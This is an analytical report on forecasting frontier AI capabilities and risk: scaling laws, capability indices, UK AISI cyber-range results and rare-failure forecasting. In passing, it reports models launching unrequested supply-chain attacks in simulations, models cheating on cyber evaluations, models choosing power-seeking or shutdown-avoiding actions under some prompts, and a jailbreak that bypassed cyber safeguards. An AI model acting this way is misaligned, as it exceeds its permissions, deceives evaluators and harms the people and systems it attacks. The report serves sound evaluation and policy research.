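The disagreement is over how far post-training could improve present base models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still better systems. They add that it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better pretraining. Kaplan's comparisons show that later training added 22 points to models with about the same loss, but not where the gains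 would have stopped. To find out, a developer would have to continue reinforcement learning on one base model until the scores levelled off, then do the same with a better base model and compare the final scores.

### What a forecast of the finished system would need

Errors in forecasting pretraining loss are now a small part of the difficulty of predicting ability. The best forecasts come within about 0.003 of the true loss. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, an error of that size corresponds to about one point on the AECI, whereas GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points.

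To forecast the whole system's abilities, a forecaster would therefore start with the pretraining loss and add a curve for reinforcement learning from that particular base model, measured on tasks outside its training. They would also need scores at several reasoning budgets, up to the most that a serious attacker could afford, with the best tools and harness available. These factors have to be tested together, because a longer reasoning budget may add little before a model has learned to reason but could help a great deal after reinforcement learning. The developer would also have to settle its plans for later training early enough for the forecast to describe the product it releases.

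Even a complete set of tests measures a system only as it was when tested. On ARC-AGI-1, an evaluator who kept to the $10,000 limit would have recorded 75.7% for a model that could score 87.5% with a larger computing budget. As computing gets cheaper, more users can afford that larger budget. Users can also write better harnesses, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it further.

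Outside testers may also see less of a model's abilities than later users do. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, argued that the UK government's AI testers seemed to have had only shallow access to the model, and that users with far more time and newer techniques might well find dangerous abilities that such testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. This access shows more of what a model can do today, but testers still can't use techniques invented later.

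## From test scores to dangerous capabilities and actual risk

Even with an exact forecast of a model's test scores, a regulator would not know how much harm the model will do, because the tests may not resemble harmful tasks and the harm also depends on how people use the model.

### Tests that stand in for harmful tasks

Testers can't ask a model to attack a real hospital or make a real pathogen, so they use substitutes. The easiest to run is a proxy task, a small, self-contained problem that requires one of the same skills. In cybersecurity, these are often capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

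The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on such challenges since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model solved 73% of the expert-level ones. No model had solved any expert-level challenge before April 2025. But these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

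Proxy tasks also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model's training data may have included information about the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. A model can also get a high score by cheating, so testers have to check how it reached its answer. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

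Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model, then compare how well the two groups do. This design suits biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers about the steps in creating a biological threat, by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial also tested only written answers, and a person with an accurate plan may still fail in the laboratory.

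Small trials like this can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 20% of people can complete a task without a model and 40% can with one. With 25 people in each group, a standard statistical test would miss this difference more than half the time. Larger trials take longer to organise, and by the time they finish, developers may have released better models. Volunteers may also be less persistent than real attackers, and a trial with novices provides little evidence of how much a model would help an expert team.

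### The UK's simulated company networks

When a model can act without human help, testers can let it try a whole attack in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. AISI's first main example was The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimated that a human expert would take 20 hours to complete the task.

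| AISI's report | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 steps on average |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | Finished 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 |
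| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough success rate, so the increase from 3 to 6 successes between the earlier and later versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed.

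AISI planted a route into The Last Ones for models to find. The Last Ones also has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy, the network of an invented research company, was meant to be much harder. It had been through a security design review and had no planted route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke in after 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

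Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This makes the result much more worrying than a high score on known flaws.

The test still made the attack easier in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, but the models had no login credentials or internet access. The network had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure their capabilities without the limits OpenAI places on public use.

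Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. More runs would narrow that range, but only for this one network. A company with different software and a security team on duty could be easier or harder to attack.

Testers also mean different things by a "hardened" target. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its top level, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thought its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Yet *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". Both can be right if Irregular's targets had stronger defences than Zero Energy.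 A capability threshold that uses the word "hardened" needs to specify which defences the target must have.

### Whether earlier scores gave warning

AISI had been tracking the length of narrow cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by its estimate of how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means a 2.8-fold increase over a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold increase over a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

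The trend's direction was right, but it did not establish when a model would break into a hardened network. AISI warned that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems. The tests were also becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests couldn't measure how much better the next model was.

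Irregular's results show the same problem. On its narrow network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. They scored 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 51% and 52% on evading detection. Nobody could have predicted from these gaps that Sol would fail every run on Zero Energy and Astra would pass every completed one. Part of the difference may come from the test conditions, since AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

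Partial scores on a whole attack are more useful. Opus 4.6 was completing half of The Last Ones before any model had finished it. When a task has many steps, modest gains at each step can suddenly increase the number of completed attacks. AISI first used Zero Energy on these three OpenAI models, so there were no older scores to extrapolate from.

OpenAI had a warning about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, because the model did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In September, InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and had built working attacks on them. But these results came from testing a model that OpenAI had already trained, not from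 forecasts based on earlier models. The later result still surprised AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post that Constantin quotes.

A government that had followed all these scores would have had good reason to expect models to beat harder ranges, but little basis to predict that one OpenAI model would fail Zero Energy completely and the next would beat it every time.

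### The same capability with different amounts of harm

A dangerous capability causes harm only when somebody uses it successfully against a real target. One simple way to estimate the damage is to multiply:

Expected damage = hostile users × attempts per user × share of attempts that safeguards let through × chance that the model succeeds against an undefended target × chance that defenders fail to stop it × damage per success

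The table starts with a hypothetical model and changes one factor at a time. The model succeeds in 30% of its attempts against undefended targets. It has 1,000 hostile users who each make 10 attempts, and its safeguards let through 41% of those attempts. Defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each break-in costs $100,000.

| Situation | Expected break-ins | Expected damage |
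|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 615 | $61.5 million |
| Vetting leaves only 10 hostile users | 6 | $0.6 million |
| Safeguards let through 8.5% | 128 | $12.8 million |
| Users remove the safeguards | 1,500 | $150 million |
| Defenders fail to stop only 10% | 123 | $12.3 million |
| Each user makes 100 attempts | 6,150 | $615 million |

The model has the same capability in every row, but the highest damage is a thousand times the lowest. Raising its success rate from 30% to 60% would only double the damage.

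The two figures for safeguards come from OpenAI, which reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Such averages can mislead because attackers share methods that work. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of getting around safeguards) for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. If half the hostile users in the example had such a jailbreak, safeguards that normally let through 8.5% of requests would let through 54%, and expected damage would be $81 million, more than at the starting point.

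GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used the similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The scores alone can't settle that argument, because a restricted model may cause less harm than a public one with the same score.

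Restrictions on one company's model also delay the spread of its capabilities for only a limited time. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it.

AI may change attackers' intent less than the number of attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The number of attacks also depends on cost. At the typical costs on Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 23 break-ins with GPT-6 Astra and about 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

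Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn about the flaw it repairs.

Reports of actual attacks rose later than the models' test scores. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely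 available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

Attackers were therefore doing damage without the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. A regulator that watched only the strongest model would have missed much of the increase in risk.

The multiplication is too simple to give a reliable forecast. Most of the numbers are unknown, and they affect one another. For example, a more capable model may attract more attackers but also lead companies to spend more on defence. The multiplication is more useful for comparing policies or finding which unknown number matters most.

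### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

How widely a model is used also matters, even when it almost always behaves well. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. A tester who tries a thousand requests will almost certainly see none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps.

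1. Collect a few hundred requests of the kind that users will send.
2. For each request, estimate its elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It can be far below 1% and still be measurable.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to them.
4. Extend the curve to the number of requests expected after release.

The curve has the form

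−ln Q(n) = K·n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, and K and k are fitted constants. In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 requests.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
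| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, it would probably have seen only safe answers. The probabilities show that some requests are much more likely than others to produce an unsafe answer, and that a larger set will probably contain requests that are even more likely to do so.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, fitted the curve to a small sample and checked it against a larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability.

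Across all settings for this test, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

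In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would produce such an answer more than half the time.

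They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and looked for ones that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the small sample had made the model favour the bad action, the forecast of that action's highest probability in the larger sample was off by 14 percentage points on average. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may choose differently when it is carrying out a task.

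The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers break this assumption when they study a model and adapt, as AISI did in developing its jailbreak. The small sample must also contain enough extreme cases to show the shape of the curve. Because the forecast uses only ten requests, a few unusual ones can change it.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. Within that range, a developer could use 1,000 test requests to forecast behaviour over a million uses, but not over billions. The forecast also covers only one finished model and one behaviour that the testers already know how to recognise. It can't predict how often the next model will do the same thing.

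### Abilities and dispositions

An ability is what a model can do when it tries, and a disposition is what it tends to do when it has a choice. One model may be able to write malicious code but almost always refuse to, while another that is worse at writing it may attempt it without permission.

Abilities often improve with scale because developers keep training models to predict text and solve problems better. No comparable objective pushes every developer's models towards the same disposition. Developers choose which behaviour to reward in post-training, and changing that choice can make a model more cautious or more reckless without changing its pretraining loss. Behaviour also depends on the instructions and the situation, so no single number measures a disposition the way the loss measures text prediction.

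A model's dispositions can move in different directions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused harmful cyber requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it also launched unrequested attacks more often. AISI ran ordinary cyber tests in simulated environments, with the filters meant to block such actions switched off. Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. No real systems were involved, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). The 29.2% figure applies only to these scenarios and can't serve as a rate for everyday use.

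Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that rude text increased smoothly with model size, but that was one tendency in one series of models. *The Hot Mess of AI*, published by Alexander Hägele and colleagues in January 2026, examines how models' failures change as the models become more capable. It separates consistent errors, as if the model were pursuing the wrong goal, from errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Failures became less consistent the longer models reasoned or acted, but the effect of model size differed between experiments. These findings fall short of a formula that could predict the next model's behaviour.

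A model's dispositions matter to risk because it can cause harm without a hostile user. If agents carried out 10 million ordinary tasks, and in one task in 100,000 the agent attacked a system it had no permission to touch, there would be 100 unsanctioned attacks. Such attacks may not require much skill. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

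## Extrapolating progress over calendar time

A scaling law relates loss to compute, not to time, but a government that wants to hire testers, fund defences or pass a law needs to know roughly when a capability will arrive. Forecasters usually plot the best models' scores against release dates, fit a line and extend it. Most of these forecasts use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon as the score.

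### How Epoch AI builds its index

No single benchmark can track progress over several years. Early models score close to zero on the hard tests, and later models score close to 100% on the easy ones. The ECI joins many benchmarks together using item response theory, a method from exam design:

Expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the set that best fits the known scores. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one connects the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

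The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace.

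### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon puts ability into hours. It takes four steps:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds of work to many hours.
2. Time skilled people doing them.
3. Have the model attempt each task several times.
4. Fit a curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and find the task length at which the rate is 50%.

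The curve is:

Chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long a person would take, so the model may finish such a task much faster.

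The table shows an invented model with a horizon of 5 hours and a k of 1.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 83% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 11% |

This model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 75 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 3 minutes. Those limits would matter to an employer who needs reliable work, but an attacker who can easily retry might care more about the 11%.

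### The trends and where they broke

Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line starts in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line.

A forecaster who missed the acceleration would have been wrong by more than three years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130 in June 2024. At the slower rate of 6 points a year, the record would have reached 142 in June 2026 and 162.5 in late 2029. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

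Epoch AI dates the near-doubling of the ECI's pace to April 2024 and finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. METR had first estimated that horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to go on. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update estimated that horizons for recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

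Suppose a policymaker wants to know when models will complete tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. That is about five doublings from Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The older estimate of the doubling time gives November 2028, and the newer one gives May 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well such lines predict. It compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fits each curve to early data, scores its predictions for the following six months, then adds a data point and repeats the process. The test covers the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

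Progress had accelerated on all of these measures except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the acceleration best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

Forecasts that match over six months can differ widely later. In an invented example, one forecaster expects a gain of 14t points after t years and another expects 12t + 4t². Both predict a gain of 7 points in the first six months. After three years, one predicts 42 points and the other 72. That 30-point gap is about two years of progress at the current pace.

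The pair of lines has another weakness for forecasting. A forecaster can draw the second line only after the first reasoning models exist, so no one could have drawn it in early 2024.

WeirdML may be the exception because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in laboratory biology or political persuasion may not have sped up by the same amount.

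On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI still gave the ECI trend as 14 points a year. Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, compared with the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through the reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 reaches about 168 on the day of Fable 5.2's release, so the model was about 6 points above the line, or five months ahead of it. That gap is larger than the usual uncertainty in a single score, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days, so the result was probably not a fluke.

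### A jump or a steeper slope

Two leading models scoring above the trend line could mean that progress has jumped once or that it has become permanently faster. A single jump of 6 points would bring forward the predicted date of every later score by five months, whereas doubling the slope would halve the wait for each one.

The same question came up over Anthropic's AECI, on which METR had drawn a recent trend of 29 points a year and argued against a jump without a change in slope. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. There are too few models to distinguish this from a larger change in slope with no jump.

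The cause of a speed-up affects how long it will last. Some people attribute Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 to coding agents that help its researchers, in which case the speed-up could continue as the agents improve. nostalgebraist objects that OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it, and that each company has sped up only once. A speed-up from expanding reinforcement learning would be temporary, because a company can greatly expand it only until it takes up a large share of the computing budget. A 2025 comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes this argument about METR's trend, and estimates that the total effect would bring the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

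### The break in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published losses that gave forecasters another series to extrapolate. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to these losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until the lines meet in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

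| | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ten months | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| Time to get from 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| Time to get from 0.76 to 0.68 | 3.6 years | 6.2 months |

In February 2026, a forecaster had more than three years of fairly steady data. Extending the trend in that data to December would have given an error of about 0.11, which is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

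The scaling law can still hold when progress speeds up suddenly. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better methods and data. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.08. A company that doubles its effective compute in a year lowers its loss by 0.024. If it multiplies its effective compute by 90 the next year, its loss falls by 0.156. A chart of its loss over time bends sharply, even though the law is the same in both years.

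A forecaster could try to predict effective compute from industry averages. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates the gains from methods and data by training small models with each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

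Together these averages suggest that effective compute grows about ninefold a year. Under the invented law, the loss would then fall by about 0.08 a year, much faster than OpenAI's actual rate before February 2026 and about half its rate afterwards. The calculation is rough, since Patel and Han used runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and judged them by fairly easy benchmarks, but it shows that an industry average can be a poor guide to when one company will improve.

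Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the x-axis, which would help show how much of the bend came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to draw it.

### Explanations for the break

The most ordinary explanation is a backlog of research and computing power. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a very large run.

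gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It fits the timing well. If it is correct, the fall of 0.156 a year should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and anyone who extends the new line for several years will repeat the mistake of those who extended the old one.

The pace could also hold or increase if AI systems are taking over more of the research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Pachocki's view that AI could contribute to another burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. thezvi also expects the acceleration to continue. The losses of OpenAI's next few models would be good evidence of whether the pace is holding, especially if the company published the compute used for each.

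Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but OpenAI measured every model on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all of them and wouldn't by itself produce a bend.

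OpenAI's move to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o could have exaggerated the bend. If the new tokens are 5% longer on average and OpenAI did not correct for this, every loss from GPT-4o onward would be about 5% too high compared with GPT-4's. The correction would raise the earlier rate of improvement from 0.022 to roughly 0.034 a year and lower the later one slightly, to 0.149. The loss would still have fallen more than four times as fast after the bend.

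Anthropic's figures partly check this result, because the company uses different tokens and measures its own models. Its models' loss fell by about 10% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It fell by another 10% between Fable 5 and an unreleased model of November 2026, in about a third of the time. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and they may differ greatly in size. Still, a similar change at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's measurements produced the whole effect.

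### Attaching abilities to losses

Even a reliable date for reaching a loss of 0.70 would be of limited use without some idea of what a model with that loss can do. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics and a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 with further transformative capabilities.

He reasons that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, which is equivalent to better text prediction. The drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 is as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it is reasonable to expect it to matter. But he has no formula for predicting abilities from loss, and a single labelled data point isn't enough to derive one.

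Pachocki's predictions about oversight are more specific. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he expects the main current methods of auditing models' alignment to get worse in the same range, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated. These predictions are part of his case for common limits on training. They are easier to check than a prediction of "transformative capabilities", because testers already measure both.

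Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks models' perceived real-world performance. They can both be right, because lower losses may reliably come with better models overall even if we learn only afterwards at what loss a model first proves an important theorem or breaks into a hardened network.

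Someone could weaken Yudkowsky's objection by correctly predicting now what models with losses of 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70 will be able to do. Until then, a forecast of when models will gain a particular ability is weak both because the rate at which OpenAI's loss falls has already changed sevenfold and because nobody has specified which abilities to expect at future losses.

### Scales without a natural unit

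An extra ECI point does not necessarily represent the same gain in ability at 130 as at 170. The index is good evidence about which of two models is stronger, but the size of the gap depends on the formula that Epoch AI chose. Another formula could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, which could turn a straight trend into a curve.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks apart. Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher on the ECI, which is about four months' progress. METR estimated their time horizons at about 5 hours and 12 hours. In hours, that increase is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, which is hard to believe as a statement about ability. Counted in doublings, it amounts to about four and a half months' progress at the recent pace, close to the ECI estimate. So whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on whether it is measured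 in hours or doublings.

Loss has a real unit, the nat, but it measures error in predicting text. A fall of 0.01 nats does not correspond to a fixed improvement in mathematical or hacking ability.

The tests also change over time. People write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many of the newer ones test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. Reasoning models are particularly good at these, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the change in tests. METR's task collection has a similar change where very short tasks give way to longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, but this agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it would be if the two measures had unrelated flaws.

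*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking a scale's units before drawing conclusions from its slope, and tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number. It suggests putting models' outputs side by side to show how much the models have improved. It also favours data on how much people use AI, what they will pay for it and how it affects the economy. These measures mean more to a policymaker than an index, but they are harder to collect and lag behind the models, so they give less warning.

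## Which capabilities surprised developers, experts and the public

Disclosure can prevent a surprise only if the developer knew more than the public did. Three questions help to show what the developer knew or could have known:

1. Did anyone at the company write down a dated forecast before seeing the result?
2. Did earlier models show partial signs of the ability?
3. Did the company have evidence that it kept from outsiders?

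Someone could have predicted an ability that nobody forecast if earlier models sometimes succeeded at it. Without such early signs, the surprise would come from the model itself.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model. During those months, OpenAI and its testers were able to see what GPT-4 could do, while the public had only rumours. OpenAI had also recorded forecasts of the model's loss and some of its programming scores.

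A month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster tried to predict its MMLU score from public data. The forecaster guessed how much compute OpenAI had used, estimated the model's loss from published scaling laws, and converted the loss into a score using a line fitted to earlier models. The prediction was 79.4%, which was above the 75.2% record at the time but below the 86.4% that GPT-4 scored.

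The forecaster called the prediction of 79.4% fairly accurate because it was only about 8% below GPT-4's score of 86.4%. A reader replied that the forecast implied an error rate of 20.6%, about 50% higher than GPT-4's actual rate of 13.6%. Still, the forecast captured most of the improvement from GPT-3's score of 43.9%.

Some of the remaining error came from missing information. The forecaster guessed that GPT-4's training used 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of a later estimate, while OpenAI knew the true figure. The forecaster also expected a text-only model around the middle of the year, but GPT-4 came out earlier and could read images.

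### Reasoning models

The idea behind reasoning models was public well before the models were released. By 2022, researchers had shown that large models solve more problems when prompted to write out their working, and in 2023 OpenAI published research on training models to judge each step of a mathematical solution. But outsiders couldn't see how well such training worked on a large scale.

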